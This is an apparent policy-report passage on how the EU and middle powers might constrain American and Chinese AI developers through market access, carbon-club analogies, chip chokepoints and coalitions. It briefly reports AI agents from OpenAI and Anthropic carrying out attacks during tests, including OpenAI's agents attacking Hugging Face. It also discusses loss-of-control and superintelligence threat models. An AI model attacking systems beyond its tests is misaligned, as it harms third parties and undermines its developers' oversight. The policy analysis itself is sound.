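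In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models had carried out during tests. Some lawyers say the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as one did at Hugging Face. If the courts accept this reading, the EU could punish some accidents in American laboratories, but only after they happened. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January.

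Most leading Western developers have chosen to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to it.

Other companies have kept products out of Europe for a time. Apple brought its AI features to EU iPhones in April 2025, about half a year after their American release, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Both decisions came before the AI Act's rules for such models applied, so they are little evidence of the Act's effects, but they show how easily a company can release a product elsewhere while withholding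 it from Europe.

It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed developers' conduct outside Europe. The influence has run in both directions, since the Act drew on safety policies that developers had already published. The Act may now keep companies from abandoning tests and incident reports, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause.

Some foreign laws resemble the Act, though they are often weaker. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on uses that could do serious harm and on very large models. Its maximum fine is about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

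The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that they will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. American pressure was one reason, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

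In August 2025, however, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital laws he considered unfair to American companies. Newsit notes that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could add to these tensions.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Product rules are a poor way to reduce the carbon released in making most goods, because identical steel beams can come from a clean mill or a dirty one. A government can instead put a charge on imports. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a simple version, in which members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike the Brussels effect, this approach openly relies on a penalty.

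Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%, and let each region join or stay out in its own interest. Without a tariff, stable coalitions again achieved very little. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

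In a made-up example, a country emits 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and sells $100 billion of goods to club members. If it stays out, it faces a 3% tariff, and its exporters absorb half the tariff by lowering their prices, which costs them $1.5 billion a year. If it joins, every $25 on the carbon price leads its companies to cut another 10% of their emissions, at an average cost per tonne of half the carbon price. The carbon payments cost the country as a whole nothing, because its own government collects them.

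| Agreed carbon price | Emissions cut | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 30 million tonnes | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| $50 | 60 million tonnes | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Indifferent |
| $100 | 120 million tonnes | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | No |

When the carbon price doubles, the country makes twice the cuts at twice the average cost, so joining costs four times as much. The penalty for staying out does not change, so only a tariff above 12% would persuade this country to join at $100.

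A uniform tariff is crude because it penalizes a country that does too little about its coal plants by taxing unrelated exports, such as shoes and software. Nordhaus still preferred it to a charge on the carbon content of exports because most of a country's emissions come from goods and services used at home, such as electricity and transport, so a carbon charge would be a weak penalty.

A uniform tariff would conflict with current trade law. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend that law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but it would be hard to get the countries facing the tariff to agree. Without the amendment, those countries could retaliate with their own tariffs, and the club's members would have to decide whether the carbon price was worth a trade war.

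### What the EU charges for a tonne of steel

The EU chose the narrower kind of charge. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making these goods, at the price European companies pay for emission permits. Because European producers still get many permits free, importers receive a matching allowance:

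**charge = (emissions − free allowance) × carbon price**

They can also subtract any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad.

*EU Steelmaking* (2026), a briefing by the carbon-pricing campaign group Sandbag, calculates the charge for a tonne of hot-rolled steel, a basic product that sells for about €600. The carbon price in early 2026 was €75.36.

| Imported steel | Tonnes of CO₂ counted | Free allowance | Charge in 2026 |
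|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, without verified data from the mill | 3.49 | 1.34 | €162 |
| Chinese, with verified data for average emissions | 1.84 | 1.14 | €53 |
| Made with natural gas instead of coal, with verified data | 0.70 | 0.47 | €17 |

For the second row, the charge is (1.84 − 1.14) × 75.36 ≈ €53, or about 9% of the price of the steel. Without verified data, the importer has to use a standard emissions value for the country plus a 10% markup, which triples the charge. Measuring emissions can therefore lower the charge even before the producer reduces them.

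The reward for cleaner production is smaller. A mill that switched from coal to gas would save its customer about €36 a tonne, and Sandbag notes that gas-based steel currently costs more to make. The reward will grow as the EU withdraws the free allowances, a phase-out it plans to complete in 2034. At the same carbon price, the charge on average Chinese steel would then be 1.84 × 75.36 = €139 a tonne.

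Chinese mills can also lower the charge without reducing their emissions, by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Sandbag acknowledges that the charge is based only on exported goods, not on the rest of a country's production.

### The first year

No importer has paid the charge yet. It has applied to imports since January 2026, but the EU won't start selling certificates until 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand in certificates for their 2026 imports, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. The certificate price had risen to €82.32 by the third quarter of 2026.

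Companies are already planning for the cost of carbon border charges. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs and Emissions Data Reshape European Procurement of Indian Steel* reports that European buyers of Indian steel want contracts that make the mills bear this cost. In Silva (2026), *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, an adviser at the consultancy EY says the charges are already changing where steel goes.

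The trade figures do not yet show this clearly. EU imports of one common type of Indian steel rose to 517,000 tonnes in the first seven months of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. This rise does not rule out harm from the carbon charge, since imports had been unusually low in early 2025, partly because Indian steel was under investigation for unfairly low prices. The EU also limits steel imports by quota, and almost all of the 2026 steel cleared customs in the three months when a new quota opened. Since July, steel above the quota has faced a 50% duty, which in most cases is several times the carbon charge.

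The penalty for a whole country is small so far. IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, estimates that the charge on Vietnamese flat steel without verified data equals a tariff of 12% to 22%. But goods subject to the charge make up only 0.7% of Vietnam's exports. Even if all of them faced the same rate, the average across all Vietnam's exports would be 0.08% to 0.15%, compared with the few percent on all goods in Nordhaus's model. The EU's carbon price is also between his $50 and $100 cases, in which clubs needed higher tariffs.

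### Do other countries price carbon because of it?

The charge could cut emissions much more by changing foreign governments' policies than by changing exporters' conduct. Suppose the EU buys 3 million tonnes of Chinese steel a year, and the charge leads the mills to emit half a tonne less carbon dioxide for each of those tonnes. That would cut emissions by 1.5 million tonnes a year. If China instead introduced a carbon price that cut emissions by 5% across the almost one billion tonnes of steel it makes each year, the cut would be nearly 90 million tonnes.

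Foreign governments have a financial reason to charge for carbon themselves. When an importer pays the EU's carbon border charge on Turkish steel, the money goes to Europe. If Turkey charges for the carbon first, it can keep some of that money. In November 2026 the EU set out how importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, and explicitly recognised Turkey's new carbon market, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

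S&P Global's *Inside CBAM's first year* (2026) claims that the charge is accelerating carbon pricing from India to Brazil. The timing fits some countries better than others:

| Country | What it did | Likely influence of the EU charge |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Passed a climate law in 2025 that set up a carbon market | Strong: the EU buys about 40% of its exports, and the government planned for the charge |
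| India | Authorised carbon trading in 2022, a year after the EU proposed the charge | Plausible, but India also had earlier trading schemes for energy savings |
| Brazil | Created a carbon market by law in 2024 | Probably modest: lawmakers had debated one for years |
| China | Added steel, cement and aluminium to its carbon market in 2025 | On timing and choice of industries, perhaps: it had announced a national market in 2015 |

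These judgements rest on timing and government statements, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of similar countries with different exposure to the charge. A new carbon market may also achieve little at first. China's permits have sold for a small fraction of the EU price, and companies receive most of them free. The EU deducts from its charge only a carbon price that the producer has effectively paid, so a government cannot spare its exporters the charge by creating a carbon market that costs them nothing.

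Britain's agreement with the EU is the clearest example of exchanging market access for a common policy. The two have agreed to link their carbon markets and exempt each other's goods from their carbon border charges. Britain has priced carbon since 2005 and will start its own border charge in January 2027. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) gives an illustrative initial rate for steel of around £10 a tonne of carbon dioxide. British steelmakers object that EU steel will be exempt a year before theirs, according to SteelOrbis' *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption*.

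### Objections from exporters, and a coalition without a penalty

India and China call the charge disguised protectionism. They also argue that it violates the principle in the UN climate treaties that rich countries should do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to act. An Indian mill pays the European price for its carbon, although the average Indian is far poorer than the average European. The EU answers that it treats all steel alike, and that without the charge its carbon price would drive production abroad.

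Sandbag's figures partly support the exporters. An efficient European blast furnace would pay only about €5 a tonne in 2026 after its free permits. Some of the gap between this and the €53 for Chinese steel comes from dirtier production, and some from a smaller free allowance. Even the gas-based steel in the table would pay more than the European furnace, though it releases much less carbon. Sandbag concludes that European steelmakers may earn back the value of their lost free permits several times over.

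Poorer exporters have another complaint. A large Chinese steel company can hire people to measure and verify its emissions, but a small producer in a country with few accredited inspectors may have to accept the standard value. The EU also keeps the revenue. It could return some of it to poorer exporting countries to pay for cleaner factories, following the model of the Montreal Protocol's fund.

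Brazil tried a friendlier approach when it hosted the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025, launching the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets with the EU, China, Britain, Canada and others. Its members want to make their carbon markets more compatible, starting with how they measure emissions. Shared measurement rules alone would help exporters, who could then report the same figures in every member's market.

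The coalition has neither a common carbon price nor a penalty for outsiders, the two main features of Nordhaus's club. Economists at Harvard and MIT had proposed a stronger version, with lower minimum prices for poorer members and a shared border charge. If both China and the EU joined, such a club would cover much of the world's heavy industry. But China would have to accept a far higher carbon price than it has now, and the EU would have to let poorer competitors pay less.

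### The shipping deal

International shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, and in principle it is a good target for rules based on market access. A shipowner can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict laws, but the vessel still has to use ports elsewhere. Under the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that break IMO standards, even if the country where the ship is registered never accepted those standards.

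In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a charge on ships' emissions by 63 votes to 16. The charge was based on two targets for how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel could release per unit of energy. Owners would pay $100 for each tonne by which they missed the stricter target and $380 for each tonne by which they missed the looser one. The money would help poorer countries switch to cleaner shipping.

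The deal needed another vote that October. A week before the vote, the US government threatened port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews, and sanctions on officials against countries that supported the charge. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

Support partly recovered in spring 2026, when 59 countries backed the original deal as a basis for talks and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five countries had switched back in favour and ten more had stopped abstaining, which suggests that the October vote did not reflect what some of them wanted. But the 59 supporters made up only 54% of the 110 countries, and adopting the charge requires two-thirds of the votes.

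On 4 December 2026 the IMO postponed adoption for a second time. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a compromise text that would replace the two targets with one, at least at first, and leave its level undecided. Shipowners who missed the target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027. Talks resume in April 2027, and even the weaker text may not get enough votes.

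Shipping companies dislike the delay because they now expect different rules in different ports. Before the meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a global system (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). The EU has charged ships for their carbon emissions since 2024, including half of those from voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU. If more large markets did the same, shipowners might press their governments harder for a single global charge.

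### Size, diversion and retaliation

An actor needs a large market to influence companies this way, and smaller countries can form one by acting together. Malta alone has almost no influence over a steelmaker or an AI developer, but as one of 27 EU members it helps set the terms for selling to about 450 million customers.

A large market still gives little control over goods that producers can sell elsewhere. India's steel exports to all countries rose by 26% in the six months to September 2026, so its mills may not depend much on European buyers. Shipping companies can also reduce what they owe the EU by adding a stop. If a container ship from Asia stopped in Morocco before Spain, the EU could otherwise charge only for the short last leg, so its rules ignore stops at certain nearby ports. AI developers could not easily replace European customers, but they can delay a product in Europe while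 selling it everywhere else.

The hardest requirement is to withstand retaliation, as the EU learned with aviation. In 2012 it began charging airlines for the carbon emissions from all flights to and from its airports. China forbade its airlines to comply and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law to shield American airlines from the charge. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents before the end of the year.

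The United States has since won concessions on the carbon border charge as well. In a trade deal in August 2025, when Trump was threatening Europe with much higher tariffs, the EU promised to apply the charge more flexibly. Refusing would have exposed its exporters to those tariffs, and the EU also relied on American weapons for Ukraine and American gas for its power stations. Blocking an American AI model would likewise hurt the European companies that had built products on it.

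Retaliation can also divide a bloc, because its members have different things to lose. The EU supported the shipping charge, but Greece and Cyprus, whose shipowners control much of Europe's merchant fleet, abstained in the October vote.

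## What middle powers can do about AI built in the United States and China

The EU backed down over airline emissions because other powers threatened its companies. In AI, a few smaller economies could make threats of their own because they control chokepoints, stages of a supply chain with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off. These economies are among the middle powers, countries that have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot decide the outcome alone. In AI, the term covers those that host no leading developer, or only a minor part of the field.

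### What middle powers hold

The chips in AI data centres pass through several such stages. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, that these machines need. In Taiwan, TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. These chips need stacks of very fast memory, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied about four-fifths of it in 2025.

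The table gives rough estimates of how soon AI developers would notice if a middle power withheld what it controls, assuming nobody had large stockpiles.

| What they could withhold | Main holders | When developers would notice | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more | Loss of American parts for the machines |
| Repairs and spare parts | Netherlands, Japan | Weeks to months | The same, plus tariffs |
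| Photoresist | Japan | Weeks to months | Tariffs, and a search for other suppliers |
| AI chips | Taiwan | Almost at once for new chips | Loss of American weapons and protection |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Within months | Tariffs, and limits on Korean factories that use American equipment |
| Customers | EU, India, Japan | At once for revenue, later for research | Tariffs, and loss of the best models |
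| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Nordic countries | At once, but only for work done there | Loss of American chips |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, India | Years | Little |
| Votes in the UN | All | No direct effect | Diplomatic pressure |

Even a complete halt in chip deliveries would leave developers with the chips they already have. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year until Taiwan cuts it off. Two years later, it has a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, but about as much as on the day of the cut-off. It can also keep improving its methods. An embargo would therefore slow AI development, but it would not stop developers from training a dangerous system if their existing data centres were powerful enough.

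Losing customers would hurt developers immediately. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States. But investors have paid for much of the industry's expansion, so lost sales would slow research only later. Most middle powers have little leverage as hosts of data centres, because the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations essay *Capability club*. Democracies cannot easily forbid researchers to emigrate, but they can pay them to stay. Middle powers can outvote the United States and China in the UN General Assembly, but neither country has to obey the result.

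### What the other side could do in return

The United States holds chokepoints too. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in San Diego, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on American equipment. If the Dutch government stopped exports to the United States, Washington could withhold the light sources, and ASML could not build those machines for anyone. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American protection against China and North Korea. If Taiwan's government cut off Nvidia, it would risk losing its main source of weapons.

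Middle powers have less left to withhold from China than from the United States. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for many Chinese customers. A new embargo would therefore mainly hold back American developers and could help China catch up. The United States would resist it more strongly as a result, unless China accepted limits at the same time.

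China can also retaliate quickly. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control in November.

Even without retaliation, an embargo encourages its targets to find other suppliers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chip-making materials to South Korea. South Korean companies bought photoresist from Belgium and developed local sources of one of the other materials, apparently without major loss of production. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. ASML's machines would be far harder to replace, but an American government that had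 lost access to them would probably spend very large sums trying.

### A coalition against superintelligence

The fullest plan for using this leverage is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. It starts from the premise that superintelligence could cause human extinction or leave one country in permanent control of the world. A middle power can neither win the race to build it nor stop the race alone, so it may resort to what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. It must also hope the superpower avoids a catastrophe on the way, which it has little control over. The paper concludes that most middle powers have an interest in stopping everyone, including their allies, from building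 superintelligence.

The paper also assumes that the race can have only one winner, because once an actor has automated every important step of AI research, its systems would improve faster than anyone else's and its lead could only grow. Nuclear powers, by contrast, can deter each other for decades. The assumption of a single winner is uncertain, since rivals have so far tended to catch up with leading models within months. Even automated research would need chips, so a leader that lost its suppliers might not stay ahead.

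Members would accept a verification system for checking that others are keeping the agreement. The plan suggests borrowing this system from a treaty such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. That treaty would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead it, while Conjecture and ControlAI ask what other countries can do if those two refuse.

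The proposed agreement would restrict trade. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop importing AI services from them. The restrictions would not apply until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so a country could show that it was willing to join without confronting a superpower as part of a small group.

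The EU and India together would meet both thresholds, with about 21% of output and 23% of the population. A group of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would have about 30% of output but only 9% of the population, so it would also need several large developing countries. Neither threshold measures control over the supply of chips, so a coalition could meet both without Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. Including Taiwan would cause a further problem, because few governments recognise it as a state.

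Voluntary coalitions tend to be stable only with two or three members, so this plan relies on trade penalties that grow as more countries join, as the Montreal Protocol's did. One superpower might eventually join to help isolate the other, but the coalition would start without the world's two largest economies. If a new member stopped buying American AI services, its companies would lose tools they use every day, while American developers would lose only one of many customers.

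Under the plan, the agreement would list forbidden kinds of AI research and fix in advance how members respond to each. The penalties would grow with the danger, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. Outsiders would therefore know what to expect, and because all members would act at once, outsiders could not single out one country for acting first. As a last resort, members could treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

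This last step has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which is hard to extend to laboratory research. Carrying out the threat would also be extremely dangerous, because an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between major powers, one of the disasters the plan is supposed to prevent.

### Pressure on one member at a time

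In an online discussion of the plan, a critic pointed out that Washington could pressure members separately and make it attractive for each to leave early. A co-author called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. But the co-author's main answer was that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A country that joined for shallower reasons might be easy to tempt away, but it would be much harder to tempt one whose leaders believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave their state at the mercy of the United States.

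Sharing the cost of retaliation, as the plan proposes, would help if the retaliation fell on only some members. Suppose the coalition has ten equal members and American tariffs cost one of them $30 billion a year. If all ten share the loss, each pays $3 billion. But if Washington imposes the same tariffs on all ten, each loses $30 billion whether or not they share. Washington can then offer one member a $30 billion exemption in return for leaving the coalition. The penalty for leaving would have to exceed that amount. Since a country that has left can refuse to pay a fine, the remaining members could penalize it only by restricting their own trade with it.

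Timing is another difficulty. The critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within two to five years, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The paper concedes that even complete isolation might then fail, which is why its plan includes self-defence. The plan would therefore work best if countries adopted it early, when fewer governments are frightened enough to join.

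MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The main designers of AI chips and the largest cloud companies are based in the United States, so a coalition without it would control only some of these.

### Leicht's case for national interests

Anton Leicht, who has written on AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should give up trying to steer American and Chinese developers. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about what such influence would take, but he thinks those requirements make it unrealistic, because the plan offers no way to back out and every member could gain a great deal by defecting.

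He expects milder pressure to fail too. When an EU rule becomes a real burden, an AI company can ask the US government for help, and the UN has no power over an issue if a major power objects. He believes rules on foreign technology companies work best while officials can settle them quietly, as they did with the EU's data-protection law, but AI now attracts attention everywhere. Open attempts to constrain American companies from abroad also hurt the case for safety rules in the United States, where supporters have to answer the charge that they are importing European ideas.

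Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for AI they cannot stop. Criminals will use it against their wealthy populations, so these countries need better defences. They could also lose tax revenue. Suppose a Spanish insurer replaces staff who cost €100 million a year with American AI that costs €40 million. If Spain collected 35% of the staff costs in taxes and contributions, it loses €35 million and recovers only €15 million from a 25% tax on the insurer's €60 million of extra profit. The United States can tax the AI company's profits and redistribute the revenue, but Spain mostly cannot.

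Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments. In an interview with Reed, Leicht favours combining supply chains across the American alliance, so that each country does what it does best.

Leicht's advice is useful against misuse and economic decline but, like other domestic defences, it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it economically suicidal. He also warns that if the next few years go badly enough, governments may feel they have no other choice.

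Since Leicht wrote in January 2026, the European Commission has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, so European enforcement is less hopeless than he suggested. But the Commission has not yet penalised either company, and he was predicting what would happen once a rule became costly.

### Proposals that ask for less

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use access to their combined markets, rather than chips, as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their commentary for Project Syndicate, describes a group that could include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members. A company could sell AI in these markets only if it tested its models before release and admitted independent auditors. The members would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on limits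 for frontier development in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The number of countries acting together matters more than control of a chokepoint. Suppose a developer has sales of $50 billion a year, and a required test would delay its new model at a cost of $2 billion. A country with 2% of those sales can threaten a loss of only $1 billion, so the developer may leave that market rather than do the test. Ten such countries acting together can threaten a loss of $10 billion, so the developer will probably do the test.

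Such a group should also be easier to hold together than an embargo, because the developers pay for most of the testing and no member has to give up a major export. Countries could still free-ride, since a developer that makes its model safer for the group will usually sell the same model elsewhere. The proposal's main weakness, which the AI Act shares, is that developers could still use untested models internally.

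ECFR reports that in 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models and all other countries together released 13. To secure access to advanced AI, it proposes a club led by the EU, with members such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, to fund joint research and share supercomputers. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in large AI computing centres, and ECFR suggests opening them to partners who pay a fair share and offer access to their own. But OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, so the club would probably need a cheaper method to catch up.

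A club of middle powers that succeeded in building frontier AI could make the world less safe. If five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a sixth with the same risk raises the combined chance from 41% to 47%. A club that stayed well behind the frontier would add much less danger, and its members could still run AI systems that no foreign government could switch off. Brookings, an American think tank, prefers a modest joint effort of this kind, focused on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched but China is already strong.

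An essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. They could supply chips, host data centres for AI companies and buy large stakes in those companies. They would also threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead if Washington refused them access.

The bargain might collapse once the United States no longer needed its allies. The essay therefore suggests that allies might demand the ability to disable American data centres if their access ended, and press for superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. According to the essay, the second safeguard would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could retrain or defeat the superintelligence.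 The essay compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Forethought and the plan from Conjecture and ControlAI give chip suppliers opposite advice because they prioritize different dangers. Supplying chips in exchange for a guaranteed share of the benefits can make sense if the main worry is American domination. But if the main worry is that developers will lose control of their AI, supplying chips brings that disaster closer, and a guaranteed share of the benefits would not protect the supplier from it.

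### The call by Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN in New York. It makes three demands, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
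2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain levels of capability.

The 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. If the Commission president's signature counts for the whole EU, they represented about a quarter of the world's output but less than a tenth of its population.

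The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). India did not sign either. Of the four chip-making economies, the Netherlands signed, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Italy and Poland, both EU members, did not add their own signatures, and that the call does not ask anyone to slow down.

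UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), and by the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed it. Stubb would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but told Politico that he was keeping other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 will take it up. The call has not yet led to an agency, and governments would still have to negotiate the capability thresholds.

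Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the AI Act and existing laws against hacking. He believes the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. His criticism applies especially to the European Commission, because its president signed the call and it can already fine developers.

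### The rules middle powers have written at home

The call is for mandatory testing, but almost no middle power requires it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. It found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have their models evaluated.

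Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Eleven had provisions in all four, and only five had more than one in each. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

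Most of the rules apply to companies that use AI, because regulators already supervised those companies. The prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody has caused harm. The public bodies that evaluate models can rarely act on their findings. Some poorer countries are more ambitious, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

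These findings support part of Leicht's case, since most middle powers have not tried to bind frontier developers. They also mean that LaForge and Orr's group would have few laws to build on. But governments can write such laws without a treaty. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home before they agree on which abilities to prohibit.

### The supply-chain declaration

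The United States has organised the chip suppliers much faster. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the materials, chips and energy that AI depends on. The American account of its purpose, given at a Hudson Institute event, was that the United States intends to win the AI race and make American-led systems the global default. By June 2026, the members included the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan as a member.

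On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes protecting AI technology and infrastructure from theft, sabotage and "hostile actors" as a shared task. It also calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and sets up working groups. The same day, the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026).

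The declaration does not name China, but Beijing saw its signatories as an exclusive bloc. China's foreign ministry said AI should benefit all humanity, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

No signatory has promised to supply the United States in all circumstances, and Bean notes that critics consider Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused. But Japan and South Korea have publicly described themselves as Washington's "aligned partners" in protecting the supply chain that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan would have them restrict. The Netherlands and Taiwan didn't sign the declaration, which may leave them slightly freer to restrict it, but they still depend on American parts and protection.

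Many governments want both good relations with Washington and limits on American companies. Norway and Finland, which launched the call for control, belong to Pax Silica. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the declaration.

### Which proposals governments might adopt

No government has proposed an embargo against American AI developers. The economies that could enforce one are tying themselves more closely to the United States, so the Conjecture and ControlAI plan currently has little support. A terrible accident could change that. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study's prediction that meaningful global coordination will come only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The attack on Hugging Face crossed borders and prompted the call within ten weeks, but it caused limited damage, and the governments that responded asked for tests and reports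 rather than an embargo.

LaForge and Orr's proposal is closer to what governments already say they want. Its first version would probably be smaller than LaForge and Orr hope, since India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the call at its launch. Canada, Australia and others could start by writing the EU's testing requirements into their own laws and accepting the same test results. A developer would then face one set of tests instead of several, and the EU would be harder to isolate if Washington threatened tariffs. Britain's AI Security Institute could do some of the testing for countries without their own experts.

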